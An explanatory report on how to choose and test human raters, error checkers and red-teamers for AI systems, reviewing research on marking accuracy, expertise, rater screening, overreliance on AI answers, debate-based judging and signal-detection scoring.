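Suto and Nádas conclude that education matters more than experience, and that a person's highest qualification in any subject predicts accuracy better than their highest qualification in biology. They suggest that the main skill is following the marking guide as its author intended. The group averages don't obviously support this ranking. Average accuracy rises by 1 percentage point from markers with no degree to those with a degree in another subject, by 1 more with a biology degree, by 3 with teaching experience and by another 2 with marking experience. Suto and Nádas attribute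 much of the experienced markers' apparent advantage to the fact that they were also more highly educated. They may be right, but about 40 people in five groups are too few to separate two closely linked causes. Their earlier study of mathematics and physics marking supports their conclusion better, because graduates with no teaching or marking experience were as accurate as people with both.

A much larger study found even less reason to choose markers by background. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington compared 97 examiners in GCSE English, which pupils take at 16, with 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other subjects. Overall, the groups marked equally accurately, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates.

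*Research into marking quality* (2009), from QCA, then England's exams authority, acknowledges that this research found no justification for recruiting by background, but QCA kept giving priority to qualified teachers. One reason to do so is public trust, because a credential can make a judge's decisions easier to defend even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Newspapers had criticised an exam board in 2005 for using people who were not teachers.

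### When experience builds skill

Ruscio (2006) contrasts clinicians with Scrabble players, who show that experience can produce real expertise. A novice plays slowly and thinks only about the next move. After a great deal of study and practice, some players can find the best move, or nearly the best, under time pressure and with little apparent effort.

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein try to explain why experience leads to skill in some fields and not in others. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuition worked well, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuition failed. They agree on two conditions. The work must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear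 feedback. The cues don't have to make an outcome certain; in poker, good moves improve the odds even though a good player loses many hands. Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling sure of a judgement is not a reliable sign that it is accurate.

Scrabble meets both conditions, because the rules never change and every move is scored immediately. Picking shares meets only the condition of quick feedback. Investors can see within days whether a price has risen, but Kahneman and Klein regard the future value of individual shares as effectively unpredictable, so investors can learn little from practice.

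Clinicians often lack the feedback they need to learn from experience. A psychologist who diagnoses depression may never find out whether the diagnosis was right, and a patient who stops coming may have recovered or given up. Doctors who predict survival do eventually learn the answer, so their case needs another explanation. The signs may be too weak, or the doctors may not compare the date of death with what they predicted months earlier.

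Journal reviewers have little to learn from. Those in the 2007 study wrote about two reviews a year for the *Annals*. Even with written feedback on each, they would have received about two comments a year, each on a different manuscript and each an editor's opinion rather than proof that a criticism was correct. The failed trials therefore don't show that feedback is useless for raters, who can get it on dozens of items a day.

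Exam markers meet the conditions so well on simple questions that newcomers catch up almost immediately. Suto and Nádas gave their markers 15 to 25 practice answers per question before the test. Earlier experience adds nothing when a short training course can teach the cues. It should matter most when the cues are real but take a long time to learn and the marking guide can't describe them, as on the Shakespeare tasks.

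Kahneman and Klein don't specify how regular the cues or how good the feedback must be, so when a study fails to find expertise, it is easy to decide afterwards that one of them must have been inadequate. An employer can use the two conditions to decide what to ask about experience, but not to calculate how much that experience is worth.

Experience is also not the same as expertise. *Clinical Reasoning*, a 2023 review of research on psychologists, describes a study in which expert therapists gave fuller and more complex accounts of a patient's problems than both trainees and therapists who were experienced but not expert. However, the study measured the quality of their reasoning, and a fuller account is not necessarily more accurate.

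### What to ask about a candidate's experience

These conditions suggest that it is more useful to ask how many similar cases a candidate has judged than how many years they have worked. Similar cases require the same kind of decision, not only knowledge of the same subject. A cardiologist with 20 years of practice has seen thousands of patients, but may never have checked a chatbot's answer about heart drugs for invented facts. Her knowledge may be essential when the rating guide is vague, as the teachers' guide was on Shakespeare, but an employer can't infer from it how carefully she reads.

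It also helps to ask how the candidate found out about their mistakes, and how soon. Someone who labelled 2,000 answers and saw the correct labels after each batch has probably learned more than someone who labelled 50,000 without ever finding out which labels were wrong. Recent cases should count for more than old ones, because the typical errors of AI systems change as developers release new models, and a rater may have learned to spot mistakes that have become rare.

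The most useful thing to know about a candidate's experience is how their work was scored. A record of agreement with secure reference answers is direct evidence of accuracy, while a supervisor's praise is much weaker evidence. Long service can be informative if the previous employer checked quality and let inaccurate people go, as exam boards do, but it is weak evidence if the employer kept everyone.

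Many candidates won't have such a record, or won't be allowed to share it. The employer can then create one by testing them on sample items. Royal-Dawson and Baird describe how Queensland's exam authority recruits markers for its core skills test in roughly this way. The authority does not require them to be teachers or to know the subject, but it wants experience of assessing work against set criteria, and it hires those who do well enough on its recruitment tasks.

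## Raters who label and compare AI outputs

AI developers have mostly chosen raters the way Queensland's exams authority chooses markers, by testing them on a sample of the work. Many projects describe their tests in detail, but few check whether the people who passed judged better than those who failed would have.

### InstructGPT's screening test

In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors had ranked a model's answers, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on those rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the contractors.

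Applicants flagged prompts and answers likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's researchers had done both exercises themselves and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. Applicants also wrote replies to some delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these replies from 1 to 7. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking and an average mark of 6 for the writing, though it applied these cut-offs flexibly.

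The contractors who passed the screening test later agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also used a second group from the same suppliers to check that its results held for other people. This group had not taken the test, and its members agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons.

If the test had picked out people with an unusually steady sense of quality, the screened group should have agreed more than the other group, but it agreed less. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and higher agreement does not prove better judgement. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the test worked. The researchers also used their own answers as the answer key, so the test favoured people who shared their taste.

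### Native speakers, specialists and reference answers

More recent projects put more weight on matching the rater to the material. NVIDIA, for example, required a relevant degree for science questions. In a Meta project described in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether chatbot answers in 47 language varieties sounded like the work of a native speaker. Meta recruited native speakers from each variety's region, so someone from Spain would not judge Mexican Spanish.

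Besides speaking the language, candidates had to label a set of test items. Meta used the results to screen more than 1,000 annotators and filter out unreliable ones. It also trained one or two experts per language, who gave the others feedback and supplied reference answers for some of the items. At least three people then rated each pair of answers from 1 to 5.

Whitehouse and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it works for any number of raters. The figure is very high for such a subjective task, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that about 20% of pairs of ratings for the same item differed by at least two points. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so two ratings picked at random would have an average squared difference of 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. If a fifth of the pairs for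 the same item differ by at least two points, the average for those pairs overall is at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The usual version of alpha for numerical ratings could then be no higher than 1 − 0.8/2.88 = 0.72. The researchers may have calculated the two figures from different sets of ratings.

It is also unclear how much the screening contributed. In a pilot, the researchers rated answers in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree. The share of ratings within a point of each other later rose from 75% to 84% for the same five languages and type of question. But by then Meta had also rewritten the prompts, clarified the guidelines and built a better rating tool. Agreement in Italian fell from 79% to 71% despite these changes.

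Employers can use items with reference answers to monitor raters as well as to screen applicants. Mixing these items into ordinary work without marking them measures how carefully people rate on a normal day, rather than how well they can do when they know it's a test. If only one or two experts per language write the reference answers, a rater who is right where the expert is wrong will look unreliable. It is safer to use only items that several experts independently answered the same way.

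### A work sample test for rating summaries

Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited people to judge computer-written summaries of articles and followed them closely enough to show what this kind of screening achieves. The team used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can sign up to do small online tasks, and considered only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%.

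The qualification test began with training, in which workers read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as whether everything in a summary also appears in the article, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on all six qualities, answering yes or no, and the researchers compared the 18 answers with their own. The last item included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

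Workers who made very few mistakes went on to an endurance test. They rated 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the article's main points, which took about an hour.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
| Followed the highlighted instruction | 138 |
| Made few enough mistakes | 26 |
| Accepted the endurance test | 19 |
| Finished it | 12 |
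| Also finished a later rating task within a week | 8 |

Nearly a third of the workers failed the attention check despite almost perfect approval rates. An approval rate shows that earlier customers paid for the work, but they may not have checked it first.

In the later task, workers compared summaries with a reference summary and gave 240 ratings each. The eight people who finished had an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 new workers who had not taken the tests. That is a large gain for screening that cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 people who passed.

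The experiment doesn't show which part of the screening produced the gain. The people who failed never did the later task, and the newcomers may not have met the approval requirement, because the task was open to any worker. The endurance test had no pass mark. People passed by finishing it, so it may have selected for patience more than judgement.

There is some evidence that the qualification score predicted agreement. In the endurance test, the four finishers who had made no mistakes in the qualification test had an alpha of 0.443, compared with 0.358 for the eight who had made a few. But one of those eight submitted most ratings faster than a person could read the article. Removing that worker raised the alpha for all 12 finishers from 0.396 to 0.454, so that worker may account for much of the gap between the two groups.

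Requiring a perfect score also turns away good raters. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right will answer all 18 correctly only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues were sensible to accept people who made a few mistakes.

High agreement doesn't show that the workers were right, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and it is easy to produce artificially. They applied a statistical filter to the 276 unscreened workers, dropping those whose answers fitted badly with everyone else's. A mild setting kept 19% of the workers and raised alpha to 0.380. A strict setting raised it to 0.754, well above the screened group's alpha, but left 12 of the 30 items without any ratings.

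In the version published in 2023, the researchers compared the selected workers with experts on part of the data. The workers agreed strongly with each other but matched the experts less well than the researchers had hoped. So the screening seems to have predicted agreement among workers much better than correctness.

### Knowledge, education and personality

Employers might prefer to sort applicants by background because it is cheaper than testing them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested several background measures on 165 people in the United States. They labelled passages from 14 published political science studies, deciding, for example, whether a text concerned fiscal policy or used moral rhetoric. People wrote most of these texts, but many people who rate AI outputs do the same job of applying a written definition to a passage.

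Each participant labelled 20 texts for one randomly assigned task. Half were texts on which ten language models had agreed most, and the other half were those on which the models had agreed least. The researchers, three doctoral students at Harvard, had independently labelled the same texts, and they scored participants by how often their labels matched each researcher's. Average agreement was 65%.

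| Characteristic | Difference in agreement, simple comparison | Difference after adjustment | Standard error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a political knowledge question | +6.3 points | +2.0 points | 4.4 |
| Follows the news at least a few times a week | +6.3 points | +1.8 points | 2.0 |
| Has a bachelor's degree | +5.1 points | +3.3 points | 3.7 |
| Has taken a related course | +3.0 points | −1.8 points | 2.6 |

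News consumption and education were statistically significant in the simple comparison, but no characteristic was significant after adjusting for the others and comparing only people who had the same task. Time spent on the survey didn't predict agreement either.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality depends more on the text and the rules than on the person, but their data don't establish that the person matters less. The adjusted estimate for having a degree is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 11. That range includes the 5-point advantage found in the unadjusted comparison, so the adjustment did not rule that advantage out.

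The measurements were also crude. The study measured political knowledge with a single question. Each person rated only 20 texts, so luck affects individual scores considerably, which would make any true correlation look weaker. The students' labels, which served as the answer key, were unreliable for some tasks. When judging whether parliamentary speeches used emotive rhetoric, the students agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (alpha of −0.02), and no characteristic can predict agreement with labels that are close to random. All the participants had also passed attention checks and had good approval rates, which excluded some of the worst raters.

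The evidence that rules matter is stronger. In one task, labellers judged whether leaders' advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. The students rewrote the instructions for this task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, though they had written the new rules themselves and were labelling the same texts for the second time. Among crowd workers, who had not seen the texts before, alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.36. But their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance, since 10 people used the old rules and 12 used the new ones.

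Better rules brought a gain of 5.5 points on the measure used to judge people's backgrounds, about the same as having a degree did in the simple comparison, so the study doesn't show that rules matter more than people. Its results do suggest that a degree or an interest in politics is unlikely to make a large difference once an employer has removed inattentive applicants. They also suggest fixing unclear instructions before blaming the raters.

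There is less evidence on personality. *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, 2012) found that both demographics and personality traits were related to accuracy among people who judged whether material was relevant to a search. In the research on interviewers, by contrast, personality barely mattered. One possible reason is that crowds of that period included many people who clicked through tasks as fast as they could, and traits such as conscientiousness may predict who does that. An attention check catches such people directly and is much harder to fake than a personality questionnaire.

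### Experts and crowd workers

Translation provides the clearest case for paying experts. Researchers long relied on crowd workers to rank machine translation systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess leading systems from a 2020 competition, using the whole document and a detailed scheme for marking errors. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Scores from some automatic measures of quality were closer to the professionals' judgements than the crowd workers' ratings were. As machine translations became more fluent, their remaining errors became harder to notice without comparing the translation closely with the original, which requires a good command of both languages.

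In other tasks the advantage is smaller or hard to see. Three members of Zhang and colleagues' laboratory, experienced in evaluating computer-written text, took the same endurance test as the crowd workers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.201, about half that of the 12 selected workers. This doesn't show that the workers were better judges, because what counts as the main point of an article is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts may have disagreed for good reasons.

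Nakamura and colleagues found that language models agreed with the doctoral students more closely than crowd workers did. The average alpha was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models agreed more closely in 11 of the 14 tasks. For routine labelling, employers could therefore consider language models as well as unselected crowd workers and experts. But the researchers wrote the instructions with a language model's help, which may have made them easier for other models to follow.

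If experts judge better than crowd workers, more experienced experts might judge better still. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising American lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about a merger. The researchers instructed it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis. The lawyers saw two answers at a time and picked the better one. Overall, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

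| Years of experience | Lawyers | Chose the answer meant to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 74.3% |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 67.5% |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 68.6% |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 63.7% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% |

(Two lawyers did not report their experience.) The most senior lawyers did little better than guessing. That fits the pattern among clinicians and journal reviewers, but the groups are small and the measure is seriously flawed, because the answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A senior partner who has learned to value short memos would score badly but might still be the best judge in the group.

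To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the amount by which the original preference exceeded 50%. Some of this preference for length may be justified, because a longer legal analysis can cover more. The researchers did not report the result by seniority, so it is unclear whether senior lawyers judged worse or cared less about length.

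The judging method affected the lawyers' accuracy more than most differences in experience did. When they scored each answer separately against a detailed checklist, the better answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, whereas they picked it 66.9% of the time when comparing answers directly. Direct comparison was also faster, taking about two minutes per judgement instead of nearly five.

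### The ceiling on agreement tests

Many screening tests compare an applicant with other people because nobody has a reliable answer key. Such tests can reveal little on hard material, as the lawyers' results show. When Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers on the same task and pair of quality levels, the two matched in 66.2% of cases (95% confidence interval 61.8% to 70.7%).

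Suppose a law firm tests applicants on 20 such comparisons and requires them to agree with the majority on at least 75%. OpenAI used the same threshold for agreement with its researchers' answers. A typical lawyer from this study, who matches the majority 66.2% of the time, would have a 28% chance of passing. If all 51 lawyers were equally good, about 14 would pass by luck, as some people do on short lie-detection tests.

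Agreement between individual lawyers was lower still, with two lawyers judging the same pair of quality levels favouring the same level only 55.3% of the time. If everyone independently picked the better answer with probability 0.669, two people would agree with probability 0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557. The lawyers' agreement was therefore about what a modest shared preference for the better answer would produce on its own. Someone who follows that preference more consistently will match the majority more often, but the preference here may depend heavily on length, so a test based on agreement could select the lawyers who most reliably choose the longer document.

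The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer, so the lawyers usually saw different texts, which must explain some of their disagreement. An employer who shows every applicant the same answers should see more agreement, and so a higher ceiling.

Choosing clearer items also helps. In the seven political science tasks on which the doctoral students agreed most, the language models matched one student 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but 66% when they disagreed. The test still needs some harder items, because items that everyone gets right don't separate applicants. It makes sense to have established experts take the test before setting a pass mark. If they average 70%, a pass mark of 75% will reject most people who are as good as they are.

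### Contested questions

An agreement test on contested questions can systematically exclude people for their opinions, which is worse than the inefficiency that a low ceiling causes in a test on checkable questions.

In a hypothetical case, 30% of a chatbot's users find jokes about religion offensive. The developer screens applicants by asking them to label 20 items as offensive or not. Six are jokes about religion, and the answer key follows the majority view. A careful applicant from the minority gets the other 14 right and scores 70%, below the 75% pass mark. A careless applicant from the majority gets four of the other items wrong, scores 80% and passes. After screening, the ratings will make it look as if almost nobody minds jokes about religion, and the developer will see the high agreement as a sign of quality.

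Raters' views affect labels of this kind. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call text written in African American English toxic. If one team were screened for agreement with a mostly conservative answer key and another with a mostly liberal one, they would produce different training data, and both would appear highly reliable.

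OpenAI's test for InstructGPT had this problem in principle, because applicants had to agree with the company's researchers about what was sensitive. OpenAI said it could not hire by demographic characteristics for legal reasons, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. This adds some relevant knowledge, but people can know a group well without sharing its views.

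For contested questions, developers should instead sample raters to represent the people whose views are supposed to count. The study of chatbot preferences by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, which had 15,000 participants in five countries, is closer to this approach than a small screened team is. Each item still needs enough raters, because if only three are drawn at random, a group that makes up a tenth of the population would be absent 73% of the time. Averaging the answers or taking a majority vote can also remove minority views, so it helps to keep the individual ratings and record who gave them.

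A developer that recruits raters by sampling can still reject people who fail attention checks or make mistakes on questions with clear answers, such as whether a reply contains a slur from a given list. It can also show people some contested items twice, a few days apart. Someone who calls the same joke offensive on Monday and harmless on Thursday is probably not reading carefully, while someone who gives the same unpopular answer both times has a stable view. This separates carelessness from disagreement without treating the majority's opinion as correct. These checks can skew the sample if, for example, people working in a second language fail them more often, so the developer should compare the people who applied with those who remained.

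The right population of raters depends on the purpose of the labels. When Meta asked whether an answer would sound natural in Mexico, people from Mexico were both the experts and the people whose opinion mattered. For a rule about offensive jokes, a developer might want to represent its users, a country's public or mainly the group that the jokes target. These choices can lead to different labels, and testing individual raters can't settle which one is right.

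## People who check AI output for errors

Raters who compare two answers have to look for differences, but someone who checks an AI's work usually sees a single answer and has to accept or reject it. The typical failure is to accept a wrong answer. For example, a company might employ checkers to review figures that a language model has copied from invoices. If most of the figures are right, a checker who approves everything will be right most of the time, and the company may take months to notice.

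People can easily miss a language model's errors because it can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied more on a model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or contradicted itself in the explanation.

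People may also be less critical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, and let them revise the mark. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the mark was too harsh, the unfairness left after revision was 22% larger under the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

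### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which people catch an AI's mistakes. They recruited 2,784 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each one ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants marked a value given with each table as correct or incorrect. The values were presented as AI-extracted, but the researchers had written them to control where the errors were. Experts had already labelled the tables, so the researchers knew the right answers.

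The researchers varied three things at random. The AI's first three values were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether first impressions lasted. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI's value was wrong in four of them.

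Neither first impressions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Participants who had to type in corrections accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% versus 66%), but this difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues report that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, some of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half of this group accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics also rejected more correct values, but in this experiment they caught enough extra errors to outweigh that.

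The advantage may be small. Beck and colleagues show it in charts but don't state it in percentage points. With about 600 people in each half, even an accuracy gap of roughly 2 points would be statistically significant.

The selection of tables also favoured sceptical people. Someone who rejected all seven values would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted all seven would have scored 43%. In most checking jobs wrong answers are much rarer, so rejecting correct answers lowers accuracy more, and the sceptics' advantage could disappear or reverse.

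The sample has another problem. Only 39% of the people who took the attitude survey came back for the task, so the researchers knew the attitudes of just 1,230 participants. The other participants, who had never taken the survey, performed about as well as the enthusiasts. If they held the usual mix of views, they should have performed somewhere between the sceptics and the enthusiasts. Either they were unusually keen on AI, or people who return for a second study are more careful than average.

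### Frequent chatbot users

Scepticism may make people look harder, but they also need to know what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied a skill that depends on knowing what AI output looks like. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, they paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one.

They started with five people and 60 articles, half of them AI-written. Four of the five never used chatbots, or used them only for things other than writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar habits, and all of them did well on the same articles. The five frequent users went on to judge 300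 articles in total, without training or feedback:

| Frequent user | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles called AI (of 150) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 12% |
| 3 | 61 | 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0.3% |

On average, a frequent user working alone was wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one article because they rarely made the same mistake.

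This is some of the best evidence that experience can predict judgement, and it fits the conditions under which experience builds skill. People who edit a chatbot's drafts see a lot of text that they know an AI wrote, so they learn its habits. The frequent users recognised words that AI systems of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-users treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and wrongly expected human writers to make fewer grammatical errors. They were also nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4, so asking applicants how good they are would not have helped.

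But the experiment compared only nine people. The frequent users worked on editing, copywriting or creative writing, so part of their advantage may come from being good with words. Their skill was also narrower than you would guess from the averages. User 2 relied heavily on vocabulary and wrongly flagged nine of 30 human articles in the round that used Claude, which they had never tried. User 3 caught nearly all the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only five of 30 by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of 30 after the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a human. An employer who had tested User 3 once, on an earlier model, would have hired someone who missed most of the articles by o1-pro.

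Recognising AI text is also a different task from noticing errors in it. Frequent users may know a chatbot's typical mistakes, but they may also like chatbots more than most people, and the enthusiasts in the emissions experiment accepted more errors. Frequent use is a good reason to test an applicant, but it doesn't replace the test.

### Enjoyment of thinking, reasoning and knowledge

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, might be better at checking AI output because checking takes effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people low in need for cognition were more likely to rely on AI too much.

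*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the same result from three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved problems like the ones in the forecasters' cognitive reflection test. They could consult an AI assistant and did so more than half the time, but on some problems it gave a wrong answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the assistant got about 46% right, while those with access got 71% right when its answer was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the assistant therefore reduced the number of problems people got right by about a third, compared with having no assistant.

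People with a higher need for cognition, higher fluid intelligence and less trust in AI were better at resisting an AI assistant's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback changed people's overall scores, but the assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy in every case.

The experiments used reflection problems as the task itself, so they don't show that a reflection test would identify good checkers of, say, medical summaries. Fluid intelligence probably helped because people who can solve a puzzle unaided can see that the assistant has got it wrong. A clever person who knows nothing about drug doses can't check them this way. Other thinking styles are no more reliable as predictors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking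 were worse at judging whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. The odds ratio was 0.72, which would lower an accuracy of 70% to 63%.

The emissions experiment gives indirect evidence of how much knowledge matters, though Beck and colleagues didn't measure what participants knew. Participants caught 82% of the values with a garbled number and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were on the screen. In one table the AI's value was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The differences of about 50 points between kinds of error suggest that employers should consider what a checker needs to know before they consider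 the checker's attitudes.

But knowledge alone isn't enough. The Greek teachers knew how to mark, yet when they thought an AI had given a harsh mark, they still left it further from a fair one.

### Judging debates between models

On some questions, no available checker knows enough to judge the answer. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate, on the theory that each system will point out the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in several set-ups (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic.

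Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That rise was statistically significant, but the 57.6% comes from only about 90 people and isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Among people who heard from a single AI arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Confidence predicted accuracy better among people who had read a debate than among the non-users of chatbots. In a larger pool of participants who read debates, 61.3% gave the right final answer. Among the 27.6% of them who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. An employer could accept confident judgements and send the others to a second judge, but only after hiring, because applicants may exaggerate their confidence.

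*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) selected its 68 judges from 650 candidates by their views on COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half doubted it. Both groups judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. This is encouraging for debate, because it can help people who start out wrong. But it is little help in deciding whom to hire, because the study chose judges to balance beliefs, not for their ability.

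### Questionnaires and planted errors

Attitude surveys and need-for-cognition questionnaires take only a few minutes, but the desirable answers are easy to guess. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of how well people detect false statements by language models, used items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Applicants for a checking job would probably know not to agree with the second. Beck's participants had no reason to pretend, because they took the attitude survey a week before a task that seemed unrelated to it, but applicants would start giving sceptical answers if employers began to hire for scepticism.

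Honest answers can also mislead. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that what the teachers in the grading experiment said about AI did not match what they did with its marks.

An applicant's behaviour is harder to fake than a claim to be careful. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five behaviours that may show someone is relying on a chatbot too much, but there was too little data to build a predictive model. For now, an employer would do better to give applicants a batch of AI answers, plant errors in some of them and see who finds them.

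The planted errors should resemble the ones the employer's own AI system makes, as Beck's did, and some should require knowledge of the subject. If the system explains its answers, the test should include the explanations, since they are part of what misleads people. A time limit close to the pace of the real job keeps applicants from spending an hour on each answer and leaves them less time to consult another chatbot. When the system changes, the employer should update the planted errors, or the employer may keep hiring people like User 3.

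### Scoring hits and false alarms

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, so the test needs two scores. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the applicant rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the applicant rejects. Suppose three applicants each check 40 answers, of which 20 contain an error:

| Applicant | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Accuracy | *d′* |
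|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 8 | 75% | 1.5 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| C | 17 | 3 | 85% | 2.1 |

A is suspicious and B is trusting, but they have the same accuracy. The last column shows that they are also equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones. It uses a formula from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. For A, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, so *d′* is 1.53. Someone who rejected answers at random would score about 0, however many they rejected. (The formula fails for rates of exactly 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to add half to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the number of items.)

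On the job, perhaps only 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong. If the applicants keep the same rates, A will miss 10 errors and reject 360 correct answers, while B will miss 40 errors and reject 90 correct answers. A's accuracy will fall to 63% and B's will rise to 87%. But A will also catch 30 more errors than B and raise 270 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary second look. That could easily be true for drug doses, but it probably isn't for restaurant reviews.

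C would be 85% accurate on the job, slightly below B, but is still the one to hire. An employer can ask people to be more or less suspicious, but teaching them to see errors they can't see is harder. If C became less suspicious and matched B's false alarm rate of 10%, C would still catch about 79% of the errors, given a *d′* of 2.1, compared with B's 60%.

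## Red-teamers who search AI systems for flaws

A red-teamer has to find ways to make a system fail, without knowing how many there are, whereas a checker decides whether a given answer is right. The most useful reports for a developer describe valid, serious flaws that the rest of the team has missed. A second report of the same flaw adds little beyond some evidence that the flaw is easy to find.

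### Overlap between testers

Suppose a system has ten flaws and two testers each find six. If they find the same six, they find six in total. If their finds are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they find 8.4 on average. If their finds overlap as little as possible, they find all ten.

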